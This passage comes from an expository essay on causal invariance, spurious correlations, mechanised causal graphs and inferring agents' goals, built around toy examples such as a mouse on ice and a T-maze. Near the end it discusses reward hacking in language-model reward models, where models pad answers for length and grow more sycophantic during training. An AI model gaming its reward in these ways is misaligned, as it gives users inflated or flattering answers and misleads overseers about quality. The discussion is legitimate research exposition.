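- the same probability of leading to each group of bisimilar states.

Zhang, Lyle and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs*, give the example of a robot that washes dishes. New wallpaper in the kitchen changes what the robot's camera records but not the result of any action, so two kitchens that differ only in wallpaper are equivalent. In the T-maze, a pill on the left with sand is likewise equivalent to a pill on the left with grass.

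Zhang and colleagues proved that causal variables provide a grouping of this kind. They consider environments that share underlying states, dynamics and rewards but differ in what the agent observes, and they assume that each environment comes from an intervention on one observed variable. Both conditions hold in every environment if we group observations by the direct causes of the reward and everything that affects those causes over time.

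The indirect causes belong on the list because an agent needs to anticipate later rewards as well as the next one. In the standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, for example, the cart's position and the pole's angle determine the current reward, but predicting future rewards also requires the velocities of the cart and pole. The researchers therefore run invariant causal prediction repeatedly, first with the reward as the target and then with each cause it finds as the target.

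They tested this on a system of three variables, where the third was a noisy copy of the second and affected nothing. Using data from three environments, the method kept the first two variables and dropped the copy. A predictor based on those two still worked perfectly when the researchers set the copy to new values, but a predictor that gave the copy any weight could be wrong by any amount.

These results assume that whatever varies between environments does not affect the reward. For example, the wallpaper can vary, but scrubbing a plate must have the same effect in every environment. The theorem therefore does not cover mazes with poisoned pills, and neither does invariant causal prediction.

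An agent can't always treat the mechanism behind its reward as fixed in this way, because a change in what its actions achieve is often the best reason to act differently. Kenton and colleagues base their definition of an agent on this kind of response. A firm that sets prices to maximize profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to fit a pipe may block the water perfectly, but it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider. The firm is an agent and the rock isn't, but we can't tell this from how well each achieves its result under existing conditions.

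### A mouse on ice

The main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses to go left or right (D), but the floor is icy, so its final position (X) is on the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and on the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The mouse's utility (U) is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't.

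A mouse that chooses right can succeed by moving as intended when the cheese is on the right, or by slipping when the cheese is on the left:

P(success | right) = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70

Choosing left succeeds in the remaining cases, with probability 0.30. The table shows what happens when p or q changes.

| p | q | Success going right | Success going left | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
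| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.45 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |

Lowering q from 0.9 to 0.6 changes the mechanism that produces the utility, and the mouse gets less cheese, but it should still go right. A changed mechanism therefore does not always require a change in behavior. Lowering q to 0.1 does require one. If the ice also changes so that the mouse usually slips, the two changes cancel out and going right is best again.

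Subtracting the two chances of success gives the general condition:

P(success | right) − P(success | left) = (2p − 1)(2q − 1)

Going right is best when this product is positive, which happens when p and q are both above one half or both below it. If either equals one half, the two actions are equally good. When p = 0.5, changing q therefore does not matter, because the ice makes the mouse's choice irrelevant.

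The size of a change in the mechanism is a poor guide to whether behavior should change. Lowering q from 0.51 to 0.49 reverses the best action, while the much larger drop from 0.9 to 0.6 does not. But a mouse that ignored the small change would lose little, since its chance of success would be only one percentage point below the best available. This shortfall in expected utility is called *regret*, and knowing it is often more useful than knowing whether the best action has changed.

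Whether a change alters the best action also depends on which actions are available. Suppose that the ice and the cheese stay the same, but the mouse can also press a lever that delivers cheese 60% of the time. When q = 0.9, going right is still the best choice. When q = 0.6, the lever is better, so the mouse must now respond to a change in q that it could ignore before the lever was added.

The mechanism-change reading therefore needs to be stricter. A change of mechanism requires a new policy only if it makes a previously optimal policy suboptimal. Whether it does depends on the goal and the available actions as well as the mechanisms.

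### Mechanised causal graphs

The ordinary causal graph for the mouse is D → X → U. Its arrows show that the mouse's choice (D) affects its position (X), which affects its utility (U), but the graph can't show that the mouse would choose differently if q were 0.1. A *mechanised causal graph* adds a node for the mechanism of each variable. These mechanisms are the mouse's decision rule for D, the slipperiness of the ice (p) for X, and the cheese's usual location (q) for U.

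Each mechanism has an arrow to its own variable. Arrows also run from p and q to the decision rule, because changing either can change the rule the mouse adopts. These arrows run opposite to D → X → U, since the rule depends on what happens after the choice.

An experimenter can find such an arrow by varying one mechanism while holding all the others fixed. For this mouse, comparing q = 0.9 with q = 0.1 would reveal the arrow, but comparing 0.9 with 0.6 would not. One failed attempt to change a system's behavior by varying a mechanism is therefore weak evidence that the behavior doesn't depend on that mechanism.

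Kenton and colleagues add a test that separates what an agent values for itself from what it values as a means. The mouse adapts to changes in the ice, but this doesn't show whether it cares about its position or only about the cheese. Suppose the experimenters deliver cheese at random, wherever the mouse ends up, and let the mouse learn this. A mouse that valued its position only as a means of getting cheese will stop adapting to the ice, while one that likes the right-hand square for its own sake will keep adapting.

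In general, the test cuts a variable off from its effects and then checks whether the decision rule still responds to that variable's mechanism. If it does, and if it stops responding once the decision itself has no effects, the variable is part of the agent's utility. (How far one can recover a whole goal from behavior is a separate problem.)

The result depends on which variables the modeler includes. If the model leaves out the cheese, the procedure classifies the mouse's position as its goal. In the three-variable model, the mechanism of U covers both where the cheese is and how much the mouse wants it, so moving the cheese and feeding the mouse beforehand would both count as changes to that mechanism. A separate variable for the cheese's location would distinguish a change in the world from a change in the goal.

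For some systems, the arrows between mechanisms show a difference that doesn't appear in the ordinary graph. Kenton and colleagues discuss a proposal to make recommendation systems safer by rewarding them for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of for actual clicks. This was meant to remove the system's incentive to change the user's opinions. But if the developers trained the user model on past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations would change the model's predictions, which would change the system's policy. The system would then be adapting to how its recommendations influence people, which Kenton and colleagues interpret as goal-directed influence. The ordinary graph is the same whether or not the user model was trained on past clicks.

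The procedure is guaranteed to recover the correct graph only under strong assumptions, including that agents respond optimally to every change. Real mice and trained networks don't always respond optimally, so experiments on them find the mechanisms they respond to, which may not be the ones they should respond to.

The decision rule violates the principle of independent mechanisms because it has incoming arrows. Knowing the rule also gives information about the other mechanisms, since a well-adapted mouse going right is evidence that (2p − 1)(2q − 1) isn't negative. Kenton and colleagues replace the principle with a weaker assumption that restricts which mechanisms can respond to others. They warn that methods based on independent mechanisms may not apply to data generated by agents, such as sociological data or records of reinforcement learning during training.

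### Which mechanisms can matter

The arrows into a decision rule correspond to a concept from game theory, which *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (Koller and Milch, 2001) illustrates with an example. Alice wants an ocean view from her patio and considers poisoning a tree that belongs to her neighbor, Bob. He can't tell whether she has poisoned it, but he can see whether it is getting sick and call a tree doctor. To choose well, Alice needs to know how Bob would respond to a sick tree, but Bob doesn't need to know Alice's plans. Once he sees the tree's condition, its chance of survival no longer depends on whether she poisoned it.

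Bob's decision rule is *strategically relevant* to Alice's, but not vice versa. Koller and Milch defined this relation between two decisions, and *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2021) extended it to mechanisms that nobody chooses, such as the ice. In the extended sense, a mechanism is strategically relevant to a decision if changing that mechanism alone can make an optimal decision rule suboptimal.

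Koller and Milch also found a way to check this from the causal graph, called *s-reachability*. To test the mechanism of a variable V:

1. Add an extra parent to V, representing its mechanism.
2. Treat the decision, and everything the agent observes when making it, as known.
3. Check whether any open path connects the extra parent to a part of the agent's utility that the decision can affect.

A known variable blocks a path if it is a link in a causal chain or a common cause of its neighbors on the path. A common effect of its neighbors blocks the path unless that effect, or something downstream of it, is known.

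The mouse observes nothing before it chooses, so the mechanisms of both X and U have open paths to its utility, and both pass the test.

Suppose the agent in the T-maze can see both the pill and the floor. Only the utility's mechanism passes, and this is the mechanism that changes when the pills become poisonous. The mechanisms that place the pill and lay the floor fail because they can affect the utility only through things the agent already knows. This result matches the intuition that the agent should care about poison and ignore the floor, and it doesn't require comparing environments. If the agent couldn't see the pill, the mechanisms for the pill, the floor and the coin toss would all pass, because the floor would then be useful evidence of the pill's location.

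If a mechanism fails the test, changing it can't change which decision rule is optimal. Changing a mechanism that passes can alter the optimal rule in at least one model with the same graph, but that may not be the model at hand. For example, q passes even when p = 0.5, although no change in q matters there. The test uses only the graph's arrows, so it can't distinguish lowering q to 0.6 from lowering it to 0.1. Determining whether a particular change to a passing mechanism matters still requires a calculation like the one for the mouse.

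The T-maze result also relies on a strict standard of optimality. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) compares it with the ordinary standard, which requires a decision rule to be good only in situations that can occur. Under the ordinary standard, following the floor is optimal in mazes with the usual pairing, because it finds the pill every time, but it stops being optimal when the pairing breaks. The way the mazes are generated is therefore relevant under that standard.

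S-reachability corresponds to the strict standard, which also requires good decisions in situations with zero probability, such as a maze with sand and a pill on the right. An agent meets this standard by following the pill but not by following the floor. The causal graph doesn't determine which standard to use, so designers who want the agent to follow the pill, even though they expect only ordinary mazes, are in effect choosing the strict one.

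### Equal consequences and equal best actions

Bisimulation is too strict for finding changes that require different behavior. Suppose we treat each setting of the ice and the cheese as a state in which the mouse makes a single choice. Going right is the best action at both q = 0.9 and q = 0.6, but the two states are not bisimilar because going right is less successful at q = 0.6. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Bisimulation Metrics* (2024) notes that bisimulation requires states to match under every action, including bad ones, although people usually care about the best one. *Generalization Across Observation Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that even an infinitesimal difference in rewards or dynamics makes two states count as different.

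A *bisimulation metric* gives a distance instead of a yes-or-no answer. For a single choice, the distance between two situations is the largest difference between them in any one action's expected reward. The table lists these distances for the mouse, with p = 0.75.

| Change in q | Distance | Best achievable success | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.70, then 0.55 | Stays the same |
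| 0.9 to 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.70 both times | Reverses |
| 0.51 to 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.505 both times | Reverses |

The distance is never smaller than the difference in the best achievable reward, a general property that *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* (2025) attributes to earlier work by Ferns and colleagues. The distance is therefore useful for estimating how well an agent could do in a new state. But it doesn't show whether the agent should act differently, since the best action reverses at a distance of 0.01 and stays the same at 0.15. *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2019) describes a more extreme case, in which two states with equal optimal value but different best actions can be arbitrarily far apart.

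Another approach is to group states by their best actions. In their slides, Jong and Stone propose using the policy to decide when to ignore a feature, because comparing rewards and dynamics requires a true model of the environment. *Contrastive Behavioral Similarity Embeddings for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses a similar idea to define a distance between states, which is small when the optimal actions are similar both in those states and in later ones. This measure would group q = 0.9 with q = 0.6 and separate 0.51 from 0.49, which is right for deciding how to act.

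This grouping requires knowing the optimal policy first, and someone judging whether a trained agent was right to ignore a change may not know it. The grouping also depends on which actions are available, so adding the lever separates q = 0.9 from q = 0.6. Bisimulation makes more distinctions than the mouse needs for its present choice, but some become useful when its options change.

### Changes the agent cannot detect

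The calculations so far assume that the mouse knows p and q. If q falls to 0.1 and the mouse knows about the change, it goes left and finds the cheese 70% of the time. If it doesn't know about the same change, it goes right and finds the cheese only 30% of the time.

Hammond and colleagues call a change *pre-policy* if the agent learns of it before choosing its policy, and *post-policy* if the agent has no chance to adapt. In their main example, a firm's hiring software can see whether an applicant went to university but not whether the applicant is hard-working, as half of them are. Suppose that nobody usually goes to university and the firm has set its software to reject graduates. If someone then sends every worker to university, the average worker loses 1.5 and gets no job. If the firm instead learns of the plan before it sets the software, it knows that a degree no longer indicates anything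 about the applicant, and its best response is to hire everyone. A job is worth 5 to a worker, so the average worker then gains 3.5.

An animal or machine that learns by trial and error can become aware of a change through repetition. Kenton and colleagues imagine putting the mouse in the same squares many times. If the experimenters change the cheese's usual location in every trial, the mouse can learn the new value of q. If they move the cheese in only one trial, after the mouse has finished learning, it can't respond. A system that doesn't respond to a change in a single episode might therefore still respond to a lasting change.

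If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, an existing thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat alone isn't an agent on Kenton and colleagues' definition. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Similarly, a policy learned by reinforcement learning generally isn't an agent once training has ended, but the training process is. For example, a pill-follower with a fixed policy will keep collecting pills after they become poisonous, even though retraining would produce a different policy.

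A system with fixed parameters can still adapt. If training covers many values of q and the mouse can remember earlier trials, it can learn a single fixed policy of going left after a run of failures on the right. Many current AI systems adapt similarly, responding to information in their context while their parameters stay the same. We can describe this as a new policy or as an old policy with more inputs, depending on how we draw the model, as with the colored pills.

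Whether a system ought to track a change it can't detect depends on whether we evaluate its outcomes or its decision rule. If we judge only the outcome, the mouse should go left as soon as q falls to 0.1. But a decision rule can use only the information available to the agent, so a mouse that can't distinguish the two settings has to act the same way in both. If q has switched to 0.1 with probability r, the overall chance of cheese on the right is 0.9 − 0.8r. Going right is then the best choice as long as r is less than one half, even if the mouse happens to find nothing there.

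A change the agent can't detect can still be a reason to give it better information. If r = 0.3, a mouse that always goes right succeeds 58% of the time. If it could tell which setting it was in, it would succeed 70% of the time, so detection could raise its success rate by up to 12 percentage points. Any fault lies with whoever could have given the mouse a cheap sensor but didn't.

In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) describe it as an idealized case when an agent knows exactly which shift has occurred. Real agents often have to infer the change from observable signs, and the most convenient sign may have no effect on the outcome. If the wallpaper changed whenever the cheese moved, a mouse that ignored the wallpaper would miss useful evidence that the cheese had moved.

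## What "spurious" means when a correlated cue is useful evidence

Changing a cause of an outcome changes the outcome, but a feature only has to vary with the outcome to be evidence about it. Wallpaper can indicate where cheese is even though changing the wallpaper wouldn't move the cheese, so a mouse that ignores it for that reason is confusing causes with evidence. Agents often can't observe the causes and have to act on whatever evidence they have. The causal criterion's conclusion, that behavior ought to ignore any feature that merely accompanies the outcome, therefore needs a separate argument.

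### A hidden pill

Suppose the floor of the T-maze correctly indicates the pill's side in 90% of mazes, with sand for left and grass for right. The floor still has no effect on the pill or the utility. The table compares following the floor with the best policy that ignores it.

| What the agent sees | Match rate | Success following the floor | Success ignoring the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor only | 0.9 | 90% | 50%, by guessing |
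| Floor and pill | 0.9 | 90% | 100%, by following the pill |
| Floor only | 0.1 | 10% | 50%, by guessing |

An agent that ignores the floor loses 40 percentage points of accuracy when the pill is hidden, but nothing when the pill is clearly visible. If the agent sees the pill dimly and its eyes disagree with the floor, it should trust the floor if its eyes are right 80% of the time, but trust its eyes if they are right 95% of the time.

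The last row shows the risk of relying on the floor. But the floor is useless only at a match rate of 0.5. At 0.1 it is as informative as at 0.9, because an agent that knew about the reversal could choose the opposite of what the floor indicates and succeed 90% of the time.

If the agent can't know which rate applies, the right policy depends on what the designers want. Following the floor has higher expected success than guessing if a reversal is less than 50% likely. Designers who care only about the worst case should prefer guessing, which succeeds half the time at either rate.

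The causal graph from the floor to the utility is the same in all these cases, so it can't by itself determine whether the agent should use the floor. That also depends on what else the agent observes and which shifts the designers expect.

*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a simulated analogue of Colored MNIST in which color matches the label with probability *p* in training and 1 − *p* in the test. At *p* = 0.98, an ordinarily trained model was right on only 14% of the test data, while a predictor restricted to shape stayed near 85%. This is strong evidence about what happens when a correlation completely reverses, but it doesn't measure how often that happens.

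Smaller shifts may affect only some non-causal features. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of predicting skin cancer from two causes and two symptoms. The new patients have a different skin tone from those in the training data, which changes how one symptom relates to the disease. If the other symptom's relation to the disease stays the same, a predictor that uses that symptom along with the causes is stable and can be more accurate than one that uses the causes alone.

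When there are no hidden confounders and the target's own mechanism stays the same, the most accurate stable predictor uses every feature except

- direct effects of the target whose mechanisms shift, and
- anything downstream of those effects.

Applying this rule requires knowing which mechanisms will shift, and Kostin and colleagues point out that we can't learn this from the original population, however much data we have. A few labeled cases from the new population can help. For linear regression, they prove that the number of cases needed to pick the best candidate predictor is roughly inversely proportional to the gap in error between the candidates. Large shifts tend to produce large gaps, so causal knowledge is most useful when the shift is large.

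### Do causal features predict better in new environments?

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested the practical value of causal features on 16 prediction tasks, using tables of data on people's health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. For each task, they trained models in one or more environments and tested them in another.

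They classified the features using published research, government sources and advice from a medical practitioner. A feature counted as *causal* only if it almost certainly affects the target and it is hard to argue that the target affects it. The larger *arguably causal* set added features whose influence is plausible but uncertain, and features that the target may also affect. They labeled clear effects of the target *anti-causal*. When the target was diabetes, education and former smoking were causal. Obesity was only arguably causal, because insulin treatment can also cause weight gain. High blood pressure was anti-causal.

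| Task | Test environment | All features | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | New England | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Unemployment | People without a high school diploma | 26 | 21 | 11 |
| Voting | The South | 54 | 36 | 8 |
| Death in hospital | Patients insured by Medicare | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |

In all 16 tasks, models that used every feature had the best accuracy in both the old and the new environments, within statistical error. In seven tasks, models restricted to causal features also lost significantly more accuracy going from the old environments to the new ones. They lost less in only one task, predicting death in hospital, and they did so by always giving the more common answer.

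Five tasks had anti-causal features, and in all five, adding these to the causal features improved accuracy in the new environment. For unemployment, the anti-causal features included the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year. Losing a job reduces that number, so it is good evidence of unemployment without being a cause of it.

*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) retested the three feature sets on data from the same benchmark. The table gives average percent accuracy in new environments.

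| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| Neural network | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
| Group DRO (minimizes the worst group's error) | 69.6 | 73.5 | 72.3 |
| Invariant risk minimization | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 |
| VREx (penalizes unequal errors across environments) | 56.6 | 63.5 | 63.1 |

Every method did worst with the strictly causal features. But three of the five did slightly better with the arguably causal features than with all features, so the evidence against using only strictly causal features is stronger than the evidence for using all of them. With XGBoost, the most accurate method, accuracy fell in a new environment by 11.3 percentage points with causal features, 8.1 with arguably causal features and 8.2 with all features.

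### Why the causal features did worse

Nastl and Hardt don't think their results contradict the theory. In theory, a predictor based on all the direct causes has the best worst-case error when interventions on the features can be arbitrarily large. Guessing in the hidden-pill maze offers the same kind of guarantee, which can sacrifice more accuracy than it protects when shifts are mild. In their simulations, causal features did best only when the shift was strong and acted exclusively on effects of the target.

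They also suggest that environments may often differ mainly in how common each kind of case is. If the same combination of features always makes the same answer most likely, the best predictor in one environment is the best in all of them, and discarding features can only make predictions worse. Causal relations don't necessarily hold everywhere, either. Smaller classes may improve teaching results in Tennessee but do much less in California.

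In one of their tasks, the goal was to predict whether a pupil would answer a question correctly in an online learning program. Removing the variable for the skill being tested, such as rounding, improved accuracy at new schools. The skill clearly affects whether a pupil gets the answer right, but the mix of skills differed greatly between schools. A cause can therefore be a less reliable predictor in a new environment than features that aren't causes.

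The classification of features is the study's weakest point. The guarantee requires a complete set of direct causes, and five features out of 7,491 are very unlikely to include everything that affects whether a patient dies in hospital. Nastl and Hardt admit that their strict standard may exclude real causes, so they also tested the larger sets. Moving a single feature in or out made little difference, and none of 500 random subsets per task clearly beat the full set, apart from some in the online-learning task. They skipped this check for the two tasks with 7,491 features. These checks make a few classification mistakes an unlikely explanation for the results, but they can't compensate for unmeasured causes.

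Reddy and colleagues attribute the results to such unmeasured causes. State economic policy, for example, may influence both a household's income and whether it receives food stamps. If policy differs between states and isn't in the data, the relation between income and food stamps will differ too. Another feature that correlates with policy can then improve predictions even if it has no effect on food stamps, just as the floor helps when the agent can't see the pill.

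They confirmed in simulations that adding such stand-ins reduces error. Their evidence that hidden confounding explains the real data is weaker. They found every kind of distribution shift they measured, including changes in how the target depends on the features. Hidden confounders could produce this pattern, but so could differences in eligibility rules between states, which would change the target's own mechanism.

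Other researchers blame the tests. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many popular benchmarks lack the harmful shifts in spurious correlations that they are supposed to test. A model that relies on the floor will score well if the floor stays the same in the test. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) add in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that average accuracy on a varied test set can hide groups of examples where such correlations do harm. Both objections limit what average accuracy can prove, but neither shows that models restricted to causal features would have done better on the 16 tasks.

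Recent results suggest using causal knowledge without discarding other information. *CAFE* (2026) uses an approximate causal structure as a soft guide for constructing new features from existing ones. Its models kept 91% to 95% of their original performance when moved between US states and between years of census data. A rival method guided by correlations did worse than the raw features in two of the three moves. In intensive care, *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) reports good results on older patients for a model that uses only causal variables, but a fuller version of the model did better. The paper acknowledges that non-causal variables may contain information that the causal ones miss.

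Overall, the evidence is against ignoring a feature just because it isn't a cause, at least for ordinary tabular data and the shifts tested so far. There is much less evidence on rare reversals of a correlation, which are the main reason to worry about worst-case performance.

### Five meanings of "spurious"

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "spurious" itself. In statistics, a spurious correlation is usually one that isn't causal. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, examined how machine-learning researchers use the term. They searched an academic database for "spurious correlation", "spurious feature" and "shortcut", and found 713 papers with at least one citation and a free copy. They screened a random 200, kept 49, and added 16 that those papers often cited. Both researchers coded these 65 papers and agreed on categories,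 which they then applied to the rest of the search results, adding 222 relevant papers for a total of 287.

Only 12 papers used a causal definition. Most papers used at least one of four other standards. The last column of the table shows each standard applied to the maze floor when the pill is hidden.

| A correlation is spurious if... | Papers | Is the floor spurious? |
|---|---|---|
| it isn't causal | 12 (4%) | Yes, at any match rate |
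| it isn't relevant to the task | 104 (36%) | Depends on how the designers define the task |
| it doesn't generalize to new data | 126 (44%) | No if the match rate stays at 0.9, yes if it falls to 0.1 |
| a person wouldn't use it | 53 (18%) | Probably not, since a person would soon learn to use it |
| using it does harm | 80 (28%) | Not unless a wrong turn hurts someone |

These standards can conflict outside the maze as well. Bell and Wang point out that the brightness of the night sky can help predict the tides, because the moon's phase affects both. This correlation is spurious in the causal sense but stable and useful. Some groups are frequent targets of online abuse, so mentions of them are a stable sign of abusive text. That correlation may generalize well, but it can still be a bad one to use, because a filter that relies on it will wrongly remove harmless posts in which people describe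 themselves as gay or lesbian.

The 4% figure probably understates the influence of causal ideas. Bell and Wang classify Arjovsky and colleagues' definition, which concerns whether a correlation will last, as one about generalization. This definition is close to the stability reading of the causal criterion and has the same gap, since Bell and Wang found that researchers rarely specify *which* new data a correlation should generalize to.

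Defining "spurious" by relevance leaves even more to the designers' judgment. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) calls a correlation spurious if it links the target to a feature that isn't considered relevant to the task. In a standard test, a model has to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds, and the background is spurious because the designers want the model to use the bird itself. If they wanted to classify birds by habitat, the background would be relevant and the bird's own features would be spurious. The definition is clear, but someone has to decide which features are relevant before it can be applied.

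Designers choose the task and the shifts they care about, but whether using the floor helps is then a factual question. Two people who disagree about the hidden-pill maze may expect different match rates, and they can settle that by counting mazes. Bell and Wang therefore go a little too far when they conclude that spuriousness is "in the eye of the beholder".

### Naming the feature that must not matter

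Another approach is to state openly which feature a system should ignore. Victor Veitch and colleagues introduced *counterfactual invariance* in 2021 for this purpose. The analyst names a feature Z and requires that changing Z, while keeping everything it doesn't affect the same, never changes the output. If T(z) is the input as it would have been with Z = z, a predictor f is counterfactually invariant when

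f(T(z)) = f(T(z′)) for all values z and z′.

Unlike invariant causal prediction, this approach takes the choice of feature as given and asks only whether the predictor respects it.

Researchers now apply this idea to reward models for language models. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) uses answer length as its main example of Z. People may prefer longer answers even when the extra words add nothing, and a reward model trained on their choices can learn the same preference. The ideal test would compare each answer with one that differs only in length, but such pairs are very hard to create because it isn't clear what a response of length 100 would look like at length 50.

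The method therefore enforces a weaker condition, that the features used for scoring be statistically independent of length across the data. In the causal graph the paper assumes, every counterfactually invariant model meets this condition, but meeting it doesn't guarantee invariance. Suppose half the questions are factual and half ask for stories, and half the answers to each kind are long. A model that gives 1 point to short factual answers and long stories, and 0 to the others, gives an average score of one half at either length. Its scores are independent of length, but making any short answer long, or any long answer short, would change that answer's score.

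An independence test can also reject a good model if the assumed graph is wrong. Suppose 80% of long answers are correct but only 40% of short ones, because careful writers tend to write more. A model that scores only correctness gives long answers twice the average score of short ones, so it fails the test. But padding a wrong answer wouldn't raise its score, so the model is counterfactually invariant to padding. To choose the right statistical test, the analyst needs to know why length and quality are correlated.

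*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* calls both length and sycophancy spurious. On mathematical problems, its model's average reward hardly varied with answer length (the standard deviation across length groups was only 0.03), so the method largely removes the average relation between reward and length in those data. This result doesn't show whether that relation should be removed, and length could still have opposite effects on different kinds of problem that cancel out in the average.

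Sycophancy is a harder case. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes it as a tendency to go along with a user's beliefs even when they are wrong. If a user is right 90% of the time about questions that the reward model can't check, agreement with the user is evidence that an answer is correct, just as the floor is evidence of a hidden pill. Designers may still want the reward model to ignore agreement, because people often consult a language model to find out whether they are mistaken, and an answer that repeats their view is useless for that.

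Naming the feature brings back the choice that the causal criterion was supposed to avoid. The definition of counterfactual invariance allows an analyst to name correctness as Z and train a reward model to ignore it. But the choice is now explicit, so other people can challenge it by asking whether the designers would value an answer any less if only its length changed. Perhaps they wouldn't if the answer were a mathematical proof with some padding, but when a reader has asked for a short summary, length is part of what makes the answer good.

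### Cues that the agent can produce

Training can also make length worse evidence of quality, even if it was good evidence in the original data. A language model that earns more reward for longer answers can learn to add words, which is much easier than being right more often. The same can happen with agreement. The survey of reward hacking cites work showing that sycophancy increases significantly during training on human feedback, as models learn to exploit the higher reward that the reward model gives to agreement.

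In the maze, this would be like letting the agent lay the floor itself. Putting down sand doesn't move the pill to the left, so an agent that lays sand and then turns left finds the pill only half the time. The difference between causes and evidence therefore matters most for features the agent can change. If changing a feature doesn't change the outcome, rewarding the agent for producing that feature is a mistake, however well it predicted the outcome beforehand. Length is still useful for guessing which of two old answers people preferred.

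## Inferring goals and beliefs from what a system responds to

A language model that pads its answers may be trying to give good answers and wrongly treating length as a sign of quality, or it may be pursuing length itself. Length is spurious for the first goal and substantive for the second, so we can't use the causal criterion to classify length until we know which goal the model has. If the only evidence about the goal is what the model responds to, the reasoning seems circular.

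### The circularity objection

The objection has four premises:

1. Which changes matter to a system depends on its goal.
2. We infer the goal from which changes the system responds to.
3. If a system ignores a change, it may have no relevant drive, a different goal or a false belief.
4. The system's behavior doesn't show which of these explanations is correct.

We can't show from behavior alone that a system ignored a change that mattered to it, because calling the behavior a mistake already assumes a goal.

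The second premise is false when designers judge a system by their own goal. The floor-following agent in the T-maze fails to do what its designers wanted, whatever goal it may have. But designers also need to know why it fails, because a system with a false belief may only need better information, while one with the wrong goal may need retraining.

The mouse on ice fits all three explanations. The cheese used to be on the right 90% of the time and is now there only 10% of the time, but the mouse still goes right. It may do so out of habit, without pursuing a goal. It may want to be on the right-hand square, which it reaches 75% of the time despite the ice. Or it may want the cheese and believe the old odds still apply, in which case it expects to get the cheese 70% of the time.

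Two further tests would distinguish these explanations. In the first, the experimenters change the ice so that the mouse usually slides to the side it didn't choose, and they let the mouse learn this. In the second, they leave the ice unchanged and put the cheese in plain view on the left.

| Explanation | Choice on reversed ice | Choice with cheese visible on the left |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | Right | Right |
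| Wants the right-hand square | Left | Right |
| Wants cheese, has an outdated belief | Left | Left |

Premise 4 is therefore too strong if it means that no behavior could ever help. But the tests assume that the mouse notices the changes. A cheese-seeking mouse with poor eyesight would go right in the second test, just like a mouse that wants the right-hand square. The experimenters could test its eyesight too, but that test would need assumptions of its own.

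### Recovering a goal and a belief together

The best reply to the objection is that enough interventions can reveal the goal and the beliefs together, because different combinations of goals and beliefs lead to different patterns of choices. A small calculation shows how this can work in the T-maze, using numbers from a worked example in *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025).

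Suppose the agent can't see the pill. The program that makes the mazes has two settings, and setting 1 puts the pill on the left 70% of the time. The experimenters tell the agent that they will use setting 1 with probability q and otherwise put the pill on the right by hand. Going left then succeeds with probability 0.7q, and going right with probability 1 − 0.7q. The agent should therefore go left if q is above 5/7 and right if q is below 5/7.

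An experimenter who doesn't know the 70% figure can infer it from the value of q at which the agent changes its choice. The agent must believe that setting 1 puts the pill on the left with probability 1/(2q), which is 0.7 for q = 5/7. A similar test for setting 2 gives a probability of 0.1. Since the two probabilities differ, the agent believes that the setting affects the pill's location.

This calculation assumes that the agent values a pill equally on either side. If it values a pill on the right twice as much, it changes its choice at q = 20/21, and the same formula gives a belief of 52.5% instead of 70%. The experimenters can avoid this error by measuring the goal separately. They put the pill on the left by hand with probability q and on the right otherwise. The agent then changes its choice at q = 2/3, so it must value the pill on the right twice as much. Dividing 2/3 by 20/21 gives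 the correct belief, 70%.

The experimenters inferred both the agent's relative values and its belief about setting 1 from two measurements by assuming that the agent understood the probabilities they announced. An agent that valued both pills equally but treated an announced probability of 2/3 as if it were 1/2 would also have changed its choice at 2/3.

A much older result by Leonard Savage makes the reply more general. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) explains that Savage's result assigns a unique utility function and set of beliefs to an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms of rationality. But the result requires the agent to rank all possible actions, and most current AI systems don't satisfy the axioms. It also doesn't show that the agent has learned anything about the world, since one can assign beliefs and a goal even to a system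 that acts at random.

### Why robust agents need a causal model

Richens and Everitt replace the axioms with an assumption about performance. They prove that agents that do well under a very large set of changes must have learned a causal model of their environment.

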